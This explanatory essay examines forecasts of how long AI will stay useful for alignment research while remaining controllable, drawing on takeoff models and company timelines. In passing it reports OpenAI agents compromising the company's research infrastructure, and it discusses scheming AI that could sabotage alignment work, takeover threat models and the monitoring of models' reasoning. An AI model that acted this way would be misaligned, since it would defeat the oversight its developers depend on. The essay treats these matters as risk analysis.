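# Forecasts of when AI will be useful for alignment research but still manageable

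## What period is being forecast, and how is its length read from a forecast?

Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. Many plans for making advanced AI safe rely on AI to do much of this work. These plans depend on a "useful period", when AI can greatly speed up alignment research but cannot yet defeat human control. Researchers disagree about when this period starts, when it ends and whether it exists. Very few forecast it directly, so readers usually have to infer its length from forecasts of other things, such as the date when AI can do all of a company's programming.

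The reason for handing alignment research to AI is speed. AI companies use AI to build better AI, and the better it gets, the more it contributes. In a March 2025 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes this feedback loop and a competing one, in which people use AI that they can safely control to improve safety, which lets them safely use more capable AI. If alignment research depends on human researchers while capabilities research (work on making AI able to do more) does not, AI will probably become too capable for its developers to control unless they hold back. OpenAI's former superalignment team, which Carlsmith cites, therefore wanted an automated alignment researcher of about human ability, whose efforts it could then multiply with vast amounts of computing power.

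AI able to do good alignment research can probably do good capabilities research too, so whoever has it could also use it to leave the useful period quickly. The useful period would have no length if, as Leahy and co-authors argued in 2024 in a passage that Carlsmith quotes, developers must achieve alignment before they can safely get this kind of help from AI.

### The sweet spot and the spicy zone

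Carlsmith defines an "AI for AI safety sweet spot" as a range of capability in which AI can radically improve safety, if people can draw out those abilities, but has no option of disempowering humanity, given the countermeasures in place, such as monitoring and computer security. Carlsmith clarifies in a footnote that "no option" means none with more than a trivial probability of success.

"Safety" here includes measuring risk and restraining development as well as alignment research, and Carlsmith allows that each may have its own sweet spot. For example, AI might be good enough to help rivals coordinate before it is good enough to do alignment research.

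Both edges of the range depend on people as well as on the AI. Better countermeasures raise the upper edge, and AI can help build them. Two companies with the same model, one with poor security, could be on different sides of that edge, so no benchmark score will determine where it is. A commenter on the essay similarly complained that different developers have different danger lines and that humanity's survival depends on all of them. Carlsmith replied that he had tried more complicated versions and chosen the simple one.

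The sweet spot ends where AI becomes able to disempower humanity and people rely on it choosing not to. He calls the range beyond this point the "spicy zone". AI can still do alignment research there, provided that earlier work has made its motives trustworthy enough. The danger is greater when many routes to takeover are open, or when a few AIs could take over without much coordination.

The length of the period is the width of the capability range in which AI is useful but still manageable, divided by the speed at which AI crosses that range. Carlsmith worries that this range, or "sweet spot", may not exist because AI that can help enough can already take over, or that developers may pass through it too fast for it to matter. He also considers the possibility that the sweet spot lasts a decent length of time but people waste it because they cannot get useful safety work out of the AI.

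### Marks for the start and the end

The arrival of the automated coder is the usual proxy for the start of the period. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines an automated coder as AI for which the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. (All three belong to the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*.) The engineers may still be useful at that point, since the company only has to value them less than the AI. The definition also leaves out much of research, such as choosing which experiments are worth running and judging what the results mean. Forecasters call this skill research taste, and alignment research may depend on it heavily. But AI well short of an automated coder may already save alignment researchers a lot of time, so the period could start before or after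 this milestone.

A stated progress multiplier, meaning how many times faster AI progress runs with AI help than without it, looks more exact. Cotra (2026) describes one in Anthropic's safety policy in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. The company crosses the threshold when it sees or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI automation a plausible cause. But this multiplier measures progress in capabilities, and Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that existing data, mostly benchmark scores, may not show whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety. Anyone who uses either mark to date the start of the useful period is assuming that alignment research speeds up at about the same time.

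The date many forecasts give for a superhuman AI researcher can mark the end of the period. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines this milestone as roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI ones than have a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) had defined it more strictly, as AI that does the job of the best human researcher 30 times faster and runs in 30 times as many copies as the company has researchers. *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025) dropped both 30-fold requirements, so part of any difference between the dates in these two 2025 forecasts comes from the change in definition.

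The next milestone is top-expert-dominating AI, which is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The AI Futures Project describes it as able to automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. After that comes superintelligence, which is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. "Much better" means that the gap between superintelligence and the best humans is twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional.

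All of these describe how well AI works, not whether it could defeat its developers' controls. A superhuman AI researcher on secured, closely monitored machines may have no way to take over, so the period could continue after it arrives, though its arrival would speed up everything that follows. A forecast that ends the period at superintelligence probably makes it too long. Carlsmith doubts that restricting an AI's options will be enough all the way up to superintelligent agents, so such a forecast likely includes some time in the spicy zone.

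A few people directly forecast when humans would lose control of AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months. This forecast comes closest to dating the end of the useful period, but it relies on a judgement about defences that nobody has tested against such AI, and takeover may become possible before it becomes likely. AI could also stop being useful for alignment research sooner, because a scheming AI, one that pretends to be aligned while covertly pursuing other aims, might sabotage the research while humans could still shut it down.

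### The units

*Effective compute* is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. A company that doubles its training compute and makes its algorithms three times as efficient raises its effective compute sixfold. The AI Futures Project uses effective compute as its main measure, estimating how much an automated coder requires and when a company will have that much. The measure is slightly inexact because some algorithms help more in larger training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which one design multiplies effective compute by 1.1 in a small run and by 4 in a run 100,000 times larger.

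An AI's *time horizon* is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person, not the AI. An AI with an eight-hour horizon at 50% succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take the person eight hours. The same AI has a shorter horizon if the required success rate is 80%. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) gave eight hours at 50% as the level that very fast progress might have reached by August 2025. Estimating what horizon a milestone requires is mostly guesswork. In December 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project wondered whether a one-month horizon at 80% would be enough for an automated coder or whether it would need a horizon of 100 years. By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues thought it unclear whether any finite horizon would be enough.

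Kokotajlo and Lifland's *progress multiplier* is five if one week of work with AI gets a company as far as five weeks without it. They count only progress in software, with no significant growth in computing power, whereas Anthropic's threshold concerns overall progress, so "twice as fast" can mean different things in different forecasts. Faster progress shortens the useful period. As an invented example, suppose the period spans a hundredfold rise in effective compute, which grows tenfold a year without AI help. The period then lasts two years. If AI help makes all of that growth five times faster, the period lasts less than five months.

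*Labour uplift* is how many times faster researchers or engineers work with AI help. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* defines an uplift of five as AI help that is as useful to the company as making its employees work five times faster. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a small experiment by METR, which evaluates AI systems. METR gave participants eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster and randomly assigned them to one of two Claude models. Participants with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight with Opus 4.6, an uplift of 1.8. Both groups had AI, so this uplift is relative to Opus 4.6, not to working without AI.

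Labour uplift is larger than the progress multiplier it produces, because experiments still need computing time. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula from Greenblatt in which software progress grows with labour to the power 0.55. Under this formula, doubling labour alone makes progress only about 1.5 times faster.

### From dates to a length

A period's length in calendar months is a poor guide to how much research can be done in it. Kokotajlo and Lifland supposed that a superhuman coder, a similar but more demanding milestone than the automated coder, would arrive in March 2027. They guessed that human researchers alone would then need about four years to reach a superhuman AI researcher, leaving aside a 15% chance that the coder already was one. With AI doing much of the work and multiplying the pace of research by 5 at first and 25 by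 the end, their simulation gave a median time of 0.3 years, or just under four months.

Alignment research makes four years of progress in those four months only if AI speeds it up as much as it speeds up capabilities research. With a constant multiplier for alignment research, the work done is the length of the period times the multiplier, so two years at 1.5 and six months at 6 both give three years' worth. I would not call them equally safe, because people have to check results before acting on them, and six months leaves less time for that.

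A forecast may give a median date or a most likely year. The median is the date by which the forecaster gives the milestone a 50% chance of having arrived. The most likely year is often earlier, because the possible dates extend much further after it than before it. Eli Lifland's December 2025 forecast for the automated coder, since overtaken by much earlier dates, had a median of mid-2032, with a 10% chance of arrival by mid-2027 and a 10% chance of arrival after 2085, according to the AI Futures Project. The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists newspapers, including the Guardian and the Independent, that compared its old most likely year with a new model's output at median settings, so part of the shift they reported came only from the change of statistic.

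*AI 2027* is a scenario that describes one path in detail. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview, Lifland says the scenario's timeline was close to the lead author's median when the writing began. That median had moved later by publication, but 2027 was still among the years the team thought most likely, and changing the dates would have been a lot of work. The scenario has superintelligence arriving in December 2027, four months before the April 2028 median in the accompanying forecast by Kokotajlo and Lifland.

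Company statements also need to be sorted into targets and predictions. OpenAI's automated alignment researcher was a target, something the company meant to build, and a target has no probability attached. Anthropic did predict artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do almost everything) by early 2027. But Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* points out that it is unclear what probability the company gave this, since only some of its statements suggest a probability above 50%.

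Suppose, then, that a forecaster has published a proper median for the start and another for the end. Subtracting one from the other still may not give the median length. Take three futures, all equally likely:

| Future | Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2027 | 2033 | 6 years |
| B | 2029 | 2030 | 1 year |
| C | 2035 | 2036 | 1 year |
| Median | 2029 | 2033 | 1 year |

The medians are four years apart, but the median length is one year, and none of the three futures has a four-year period. Subtracting the medians combines the start date from future B with the end date from future A. With other numbers, the result could be too short instead. Averages do not have this problem (here the average length is two years and eight months, whether one subtracts the average dates or averages the three lengths), but forecasters seldom publish them, and an average is not meaningful if there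 is any chance that a milestone never arrives.

Real forecasts have the same difficulty, because the start of the period and its length are linked. In the AI Futures Project's model, 17% of all simulated futures have a feedback loop at least as strong as the one in the group's earlier model, compared with about 35% of the futures where a superhuman coder arrives in 2027. Early starts therefore tend to come with fast takeoffs, where takeoff is the passage from AI that does a substantial share of research to AI far beyond human ability. Kokotajlo is not sure that the model is right about this, because so much computing power would have accumulated by a late start that takeoff might be even faster.

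A direct forecast of the period's length is therefore best, and the AI Futures Project provides one for the time from automated coder to superintelligence. Without one, both dates should come from the same scenario or simulated future. The gap between two medians is at most a rough indication of the length, and the gap between one author's start date and another's end date is even less reliable.

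An earlier start doesn't determine the period's length either. After METR reported in November 2026 on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, moved strongly towards earlier full automation of AI research, but only moderately towards the view that progress would then keep accelerating until superintelligence. Most of these dates also leave out deliberate delay. Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial slowdown, so their dates can't be used to estimate how long the useful period would last if developers chose to stop in the middle of it. Carlsmith thinks the middle of the period may be the best time to stop if developers can stop only for a limited time.

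## What dates have AI companies set for automated research?

In July 2023 OpenAI set itself a target of solving the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years, and admitted that it might miss it. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) describes a human-level automated alignment researcher as a step towards that goal, but gives no date for it. That system would have had to arrive well before July 2027 to leave time for the remaining work, which included convincing other researchers that the problem was solved. Unlike the dates OpenAI set later, this target was specifically for alignment research.

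The team first had to make the automated researcher trustworthy. AI systems would help people grade work they could not grade alone, and automated searches would look for bad behaviour and for problems inside the model. The team would also deliberately train misaligned models to check that its methods caught them. OpenAI gave no date for the end of the useful period. The closest it came was saying that superintelligence could arrive within the decade, and AI might escape human control well before reaching that level.

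OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, spread over four years. That amount would have become a smaller share of the company's total as it bought more. About six people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that the team never received the promised amount. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team ten months into the four years.

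### OpenAI's intern and its researcher

In October 2025, OpenAI set its next dates, this time for AI research as a whole. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, presented a roadmap with an AI "research intern" by September 2026 and, as The Decoder reported, a fully autonomous researcher by March 2028. These are also targets, and Pachocki called them internal goals and said the dates might be quite wrong. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who quotes these remarks, found it unclear to what extent the dates were a prediction.

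OpenAI has also described its March 2028 goal in different ways. In October 2025, the goal was a system "capable of autonomously delivering on larger research projects", according to TechCrunch's *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*. The following June, *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) said only that AI may by then do a significant fraction of OpenAI's research in tandem with the company's researchers. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) described an automated researcher that works under human supervision. The June version is much easier to reach than the October one, so anyone checking in March 2028 whether OpenAI has succeeded will need to specify the version.

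OpenAI met the intern goal. On 6 September 2026 it announced a system that can complete clearly specified pieces of research under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. OpenAI does not seem to have weakened the goal at the last minute, since *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) had already described the intern in March as handling tasks of a few days.

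The AI intern still needs a lot of direction. OpenAI used an AI classifier to estimate how long researchers' requests to its agents would take a person and whether the agents had succeeded. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Agents did very little high-level planning, and people still set priorities and judged which results to pursue.

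Even so, researchers use these agents heavily. By mid-August the agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work. Before June, they had run for less time in total than people worked. OpenAI warns that research as a whole probably won't speed up by that much, because the tasks hardest to automate will hold it back.

Three days after the announcement, Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that OpenAI had predicted AI might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months. Christiano links to the announcement, but the 18-month figure does not appear there. Eighteen months is the time from September 2026 to March 2028, so Christiano probably treated OpenAI's target as a forecast and interpreted a supervised AI researcher as full automation.

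That second difference matters a great deal for the useful period. An AI researcher that still needs supervision could come early or midway through it. Christiano thinks the six months after full automation could bring more algorithmic progress than the nearly ten years since the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, so full automation could come close to the end of the period. Christiano's own forecast is that full automation is several months to several years away.

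In 2023 OpenAI wanted an AI built for alignment research. It now wants a general AI researcher that it can also use on alignment, and its leaders think they need one. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) doubts that anyone will soon have a satisfactory theory of how AI generalises from its training to new situations, at least without help from more powerful AI. Pachocki writes that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics but gives this a lower priority because automated research is more urgent. OpenAI also says it cannot assume alignment will keep pace with capabilities. Its March 2028 date therefore applies to alignment research only if alignment research turns out to be about as easy to automate as other AI research.

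### Anthropic's "powerful AI"

Anthropic's date is a forecast about AI's general abilities. In March 2025, in a summary of its recommendations to the White House, Anthropic wrote that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. In the full submission, Anthropic (2025) wrote more cautiously that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027", but it also stated without qualification that they will arrive during the current administration, which ends in January 2029. Greenblatt assumed that the company meant a probability of about 50% by early 2027.

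Anthropic defines powerful AI as AI that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. It can use every interface available to a person doing digital work, and it can control laboratory and factory equipment through digital connections. It can also work through tasks lasting hours, days or weeks, asking for clarification as a good employee would. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had earlier said that its developer could also run millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

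The definition does not mention alignment research, but powerful AI could presumably do it. It could also do capabilities research. Greenblatt takes the definition to imply full or nearly full automation of AI research, and considers powerful AI somewhat more capable than the superhuman AI researcher. AI that capable would come late in the period when AI is useful for alignment research but still manageable, or possibly after it. If Anthropic's forecast were right, AI should have become useful for alignment research some time before 2027.

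Amodei has since given a later and vaguer window. His January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, says powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away but might be considerably further off. Even the short estimate extends to January 2028. The following month he put the chance that it would arrive within ten years at 90–95%, according to Founderboat's *Dario Amodei CEO Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's safety policy uses a doubled pace of progress as a threshold but gives no date for it.

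### What the early-2027 date required

In November 2025 Greenblatt put the probability of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%. Anthropic had not said what milestones it expected before then, so he worked out a timeline himself. He started from the *AI 2027* scenario, where AI at this level arrives around September 2027, and judged that actual progress by October 2025 matched the scenario's June 2025. Reaching powerful AI by March 2027 would therefore require 27 months of the scenario's progress in 17 months.

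| Date | What the timeline required inside the company |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | Research engineers work 1.3 times faster with AI (the starting point) |
| March 2026 | 1.8 times faster; AI completes most tasks that take an engineer a day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times faster; AI completes most two-week tasks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times faster; AI completes most tasks that take many months |
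| December 2026 | AI does all or nearly all research engineering |
| February 2027 | AI does all or nearly all AI research |
| March 2027 | Powerful AI |

Greenblatt mainly objected that this is far too fast. Between March and June 2026, the length of task that AI usually completes would have to grow from one working day to ten, doubling about every four weeks. The doubling time in 2024 and 2025 was about 3.5 months, according to *METR Time Horizons*. Greenblatt's own projection from the trend was a 50% time horizon of 16 hours at the end of 2026 on benchmark tasks, which he thought were easier than a company's real work.

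AI that speeds up AI research could break the trend, but he expected this to happen too late for the forecast to come true. Engineers who work ten times faster might make AI progress only about 70% faster. A big enough breakthrough could also break the trend, but he thought those happened roughly once every ten years. He had more sympathy for people who distrusted the trend altogether, because AI could barely do software engineering on its own 18 months earlier. Partly for that reason, he gave a 15% chance that AI would be making engineers more than ten times faster by the end of 2026.

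At first, events stayed fairly close to the timeline. A PulseAugur summary of Greenblatt's account of AI in early April 2026 gives a speed-up of 1.6, against the 1.8 the timeline required for March. AI was ahead of schedule on huge software projects that are easy to check, such as rewriting a compiler from scratch. The timeline had AI usually completing these in October or November, but Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that it could often do so by April. Greenblatt raised his probability that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%.

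By September, AI progress on ordinary research work had fallen behind the timeline. In the timeline, AI was completing most tasks that take many months, while OpenAI was announcing an AI intern for tasks of a few days. The comparison is rough because Greenblatt had in mind randomly chosen engineering tasks at Anthropic, while OpenAI looked at tasks its researchers chose to hand over, which probably makes its agents look better. Still, OpenAI's agents seem to be somewhere between the timeline's March and June levels. Greenblatt was probably right that the timeline was too fast, but he expected December 2026 to look like the timeline's March, which now seems too slow.

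Anthropic's forecast has not failed yet. Greenblatt would call it clearly false if, at the start of July 2027, AI obviously could not automate AI research, remote scientific work or most remote office jobs.

### The missing end date

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published a date for the end of the useful period. Greenblatt's timeline suggests that Anthropic's forecast implied a period of about three and a half months, if it starts when AI can do all research engineering and ends at powerful AI. Greenblatt thought this gap could well be one to four years. Both figures leave out any useful work before engineering is fully automated, and powerful AI is only a stand-in for AI that could defeat human control.

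Company leaders have given warnings without dates. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in *Import AI 455* that now is the time when AI research will become automated from end to end. In a joint statement that Clark reproduces, signatories from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI say the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. The signatories want the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing it. Pachocki comes closest to giving a time limit, writing that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer". One reason is that OpenAI relies on reading its models' written reasoning to catch bad intentions, and this method is becoming less dependable.

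OpenAI was already having trouble controlling its AI at the intern stage. In July 2026, 20 months before its target date for the full researcher, it discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down part of its training system and paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. The useful period had not ended, because the company could still stop its AI.

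Events in August bear on whether a company can lengthen the period by holding back its best model. OpenAI found early evidence that its new model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities, and restricted where researchers could run it. Within a week, the computing power going to Astra-class models in the workloads OpenAI tracked fell by 59%. Other models made up about 85% of the drop, so total use hardly changed.

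## How long a period do takeoff models imply?

Takeoff models estimate the time between two levels of AI ability, whereas the companies gave dates. Davidson (2023) built a detailed model for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. His median estimate was that it would take about three years to get from AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them.

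Davidson studied takeoff speed partly because it matters for alignment. In the first part of the full *Takeoff speeds report*, he points out that before anyone builds AI that could cause an existential catastrophe, there may be similar AI that could not. Alignment work on this earlier AI should be especially valuable because the dangerous AI will resemble it, and a faster takeoff leaves less time for that work. Davidson meant research *on* the earlier AI, but the same AI could also do much of the research, so his takeoff overlaps heavily with the useful period.

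### From 20% of tasks to all of them

Davidson weights each task by what people earned doing it in 2020. AI can "readily" automate a task if organisations could profitably adapt the work to AI within a year and there is enough computing power to run the copies needed to replace the people doing it. The AI does not have to be in use yet. Once AI can readily automate 20% of tasks by this measure, it could add about $10 trillion a year to the world economy, since roughly half of the world's $100 trillion annual output goes to human labour and AI could do a fifth of that work.

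Davidson thinks AI that can perform 100% of cognitive tasks could very likely disempower humanity permanently if it wanted to, so the useful period probably ends before then. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a January 2023 post about the draft, he expected AI to be able to perform more than 60% of cognitive tasks, and probably more than 85%, before it could disempower humanity.

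The calculation starts with the computing power needed to train AI that can do every cognitive task. Davidson's median estimate is 10^36 FLOP (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation) with 2020 algorithms. That is about 300 billion times the 3 × 10^24 FLOP of a training run he mentions. Davidson measures progress in effective compute, so both chips and better algorithms can help close the gap.

Next comes the gap between 20% and 100%. Davidson's best guess is that full automation takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as 20% automation, so AI would reach 20% at 10^32 FLOP. The evidence for this is thin, and it points in different directions:

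- GPT-3's training run was about 300 times bigger than GPT-2's. Davidson guesses that two more jumps of that size might cover the gap, which makes it about 100,000-fold.
- People with 10% bigger brains score about five IQ points higher on average. Davidson extrapolates "heroically" to a brain ten times bigger and gets 120 points, which seems enough to cross the gap. A model ten times bigger might need 100 times the training compute, so this suggests a gap of only 100-fold.
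- Jobs are hard to automate in part, because their tasks depend on each other. AI that can take over a fifth of a job without much reorganisation may already be close to doing all of it, which narrows the gap.
- AI may be far better suited to some tasks than to others, and could automate 20% of them long before it could do the rest. This widens the gap.

Davidson considers anything from tenfold to 100-million-fold plausible.

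The last input is how fast effective compute grows. Effective compute in the largest training run is the quality of the software, times the computing power a dollar buys, times the dollars spent. Davidson estimates how fast each would grow if people did all the research. He assumes that investment rises sharply once AI can do about 6% of tasks, because people then recognize its potential. Developers can then triple their share of the world's AI chips each year, until the share reaches a cap. Effective compute grows about fivefold a year at first, and later only about 2.5-fold. At the average rate, a 10,000-fold gap takes about eight years to cross.

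### How partial automation shortens takeoff

AI that can do part of the research speeds up the rest. If AI takes over half of the tasks in a research field, the people who used to do them can move to the other half, which doubles the output per task. Companies can also run far more AI workers than there were people, and these can do the automated half much more thoroughly. But extra work on the automated tasks only partly makes up for a shortage of work on the others. Davidson guesses that even unlimited AI workers would raise productivity by at most another factor of four, so automating half of the tasks would make research between two and eight times as productive.

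If AI has automated a share x of the tasks, the formula gives a boost between 1/(1 − x) and 1/(1 − x)³. The boost is between 1.25 and about 2 at 20% automation and between 4 and 64 at 75%, so most of the acceleration comes late in the takeoff.

The full simulation applies this to software research, hardware research and the wider economy. Better software and chips raise effective compute, which lets AI automate more tasks. Economic growth increases the money available for training runs. Physical equipment still limits hardware research, and computing power for experiments still limits software research, however many AI workers there are. Without automation, the simulation's extra bottlenecks lengthen the eight years to about twelve. Automation shortens that to five.

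Davidson also ran the simulation 10,000 times with randomly chosen inputs. He threw out combinations that implied AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research and development. That removed many of the wide gaps and lowered the median gap to about 2,000-fold. In some runs, AI research was also much easier to automate than other work. The median takeoff fell to about three years.

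### Davidson's probabilities

Davidson then adjusted the results using his own judgment. He added about ten percentage points to the chance of a takeoff of less than a year, mostly because AI might improve in a sudden jump. Otherwise he made takeoff about 30% longer, since companies take time to deploy AI and to move people to new work. He did not adjust for an unusually large effort to slow down. The table gives his final figures from June 2023.

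| Chance that takeoff is shorter than this | All cognitive tasks in the economy | Tasks in AI software and hardware research |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3 years | 1 year |
| 20% | 0.8 years | 2 years |
| 50% | 3 years | 5 years |
| 80% | 10 years | 12 years |
| 90% | 20 years | 25 years |

The times for AI research are longer because they start sooner. Davidson expects AI to reach 20% of AI research tasks before it reaches 20% of tasks in the economy. The research column is the better guide to the useful period, since alignment research can benefit from AI that the rest of the economy hasn't adopted.

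The useful period would still be shorter than the five-year median. In the January post, Davidson guessed that automating 20% of AI research would make it only about 1.3 times faster, which is a small speed-up. If the useful period starts at 50% instead, and each tenfold increase in effective compute automates the same additional share of tasks, then going from 50% to 100% takes five-eighths of the tenfold increases needed to go from 20% to 100%. Those increases also come faster than the earlier ones, so the useful period would last at most about three years in a five-year takeoff.

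Davidson's sensitivity tests suggest a shorter period. He found that the training requirement affects takeoff speed more than any other input. With a median requirement of 10^31 FLOP instead of 10^36, he would have given a 40% chance of an economy-wide takeoff shorter than a year and a 70% chance of one shorter than three. If AI is easier to train, the remaining gap can be smaller, and developers can cross much of it just by using a larger share of the world's chips. The lower requirement also moves the median date of full automation from 2043 to 2033. The AI Futures Project now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, so 10^36 looks much too high and the shorter takeoffs look more relevant.

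By this measure, takeoff has probably begun. Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7 by November 2026. Davidson had guessed that automating 40% of AI research would speed it up by a factor of 1.8, so AI may now be doing a little under 40% of the cognitive work.

If the requirement for full automation stays the same, a wider gap means that partly capable AI arrives sooner and helps develop the remaining capabilities. Takeoff takes longer, but full automation also comes earlier, so a long useful period can still end early.

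The model cannot predict when the period will end. Davidson lists milestones it cannot predict, including AI that is superhuman at deception and AI that would kill everyone if it were not aligned. In his work on deployment delays, he also thinks AI that could kill everyone might plausibly come before AI actually adds $10 trillion a year to the economy. Anyone who waits for AI to transform the economy before using it for alignment could therefore miss the whole period.

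### From full automation to superintelligence

Davidson makes a separate estimate for what follows full automation. He expects superintelligence in less than a year unless people deliberately slow down.

Human researchers alone were already doubling the efficiency of software about once a year. By the time AI can do everything, Davidson expects developers to have enough computing power to increase the labour in software research more than tenfold. The AI workers would need no sleep and might think much faster than people. He concludes that the first doubling after full automation would take a month or less. AI would also have been helping to design and make chips for years by then, so computing power might be growing very fast too.

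He says this might not happen if software has become much harder to improve by then, or if researchers have to wait for expensive experiments and months-long training runs. If the training requirement turns out to be very low, below 10^28 FLOP, developers also might not have enough chips to run many AI workers when they first train one that can do the job. He expects superintelligence within a year despite such obstacles.

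This would leave very little of the useful period after full automation, so alignment researchers would have to do most of their AI-assisted work while part of that work still required people.

### When better software speeds up its own improvement

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025), from the research organisation Forethought, looks more closely at the time after full automation, when AI can do all AI research. A software intelligence explosion is accelerating progress in which AI improves AI algorithms without needing more chips. Whether progress accelerates depends on *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. For example, if doubling all the research ever done makes software four times as efficient, efficiency has doubled twice and *r* is 2.

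The mathematics is short. Call the level of software S and all research so far E. By the definition of r, S is proportional to E^r, so S grows r times as fast as E in percentage terms. With a fixed number of chips, better software lets a company run more AI researchers, or better ones, so the research done each month is proportional to S. That makes the growth rate of E proportional to S/E, and therefore the growth rate of S as well. Since E is proportional to S^(1/r), dividing S by E gives the result:

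growth rate of software ∝ S^(1 − 1/r)

When r is above 1, the exponent is positive and the growth rate rises as software improves. At exactly 1, the growth rate is constant. Below 1, ideas get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them, and the growth rate falls.

Each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The table shows the resulting doubling times for a hypothetical case in which the first doubling takes four months.

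| r | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Second and third doublings | Improvement after a year | Time to ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 2.8 and 2 months | 68-fold | 13 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 3.6 and 3.2 months | 11-fold | 25 months |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 4.8 and 5.7 months | 6-fold | 8 years and 2 months |

Lowering r from 1.2 to 0.8 prevents an explosion but only reduces the first year's improvement from 11-fold to 6-fold. Even 6-fold is far more than the twofold improvement that people alone would make in a year at Davidson's 2023 rate. So r matters a great deal for the date of superintelligence. If the useful period ends within a few doublings of full automation, r matters much less, and the length of the first doubling matters more.

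A constant r of 2 would produce infinitely good software in just under 14 months, which is impossible because a given number of chips can only do so much, however good the algorithms are. As the easy improvements run out, r has to fall. If it started at 2 and dropped by 0.1 with each doubling, it would reach 1 after ten doublings, when software would be about 1,000 times better. After that, each doubling would take longer than the one before, but the useful period would probably have ended long before then.

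Davidson and Houlden therefore need three inputs. They assume that software improves 2 to 32 times faster when AI first takes over the research, that r starts between 0.4 and 3.6, and that the limits of software lie 6 to 16 factors of ten beyond its level at full automation. From these ranges, they estimate about a 60% chance that the explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. A year of progress here means a year at the recent pace, which included growth in computing power as well as better software.

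Commenters objected that the inputs were mostly guesses, and Davidson largely agreed about the limits of software. He had interviewed people about how far they thought AI could surpass the efficiency of the human brain, and had others review the results. He called it "totally fair" to say that the true uncertainty was much wider than in the simulations. Wider uncertainty would put more probability on very dramatic explosions.

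The 60% is the chance of a large compression if AI fully automates AI research. It doesn't measure how long that automation will take. If the useful period continues past full automation, alignment researchers would probably have less than a year to deal with at least three years' worth of new capabilities.

### What the data say about r

Davidson's 2023 model already contained a version of r. He estimated that each doubling of cumulative research spending produced about 1.25 doublings of software, based on spending figures he called shaky. The research group Epoch AI introduced more careful methods in *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*.

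Ho and Whitfill (2025) give newer Epoch AI estimates in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They measured research input in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models by the number of published papers, and compared it with estimates of how fast software had improved in each field. The central estimate of r was above 1 in all three fields and highest for language models, but the uncertainty was very large, and the range of estimates included values above and below 1.

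For language models, Ho and Whitfill also tried measuring research input by OpenAI's staff and computing power from 2022 to 2025. Spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold. They give compute two-thirds of the weight, roughly its share of research spending, so combined research input grew about 3.2-fold a year. Software efficiency roughly tripled each year. Dividing the growth rate of software by the growth rate of input gives an r of about 0.96, almost exactly at the threshold between acceleration and slowdown.

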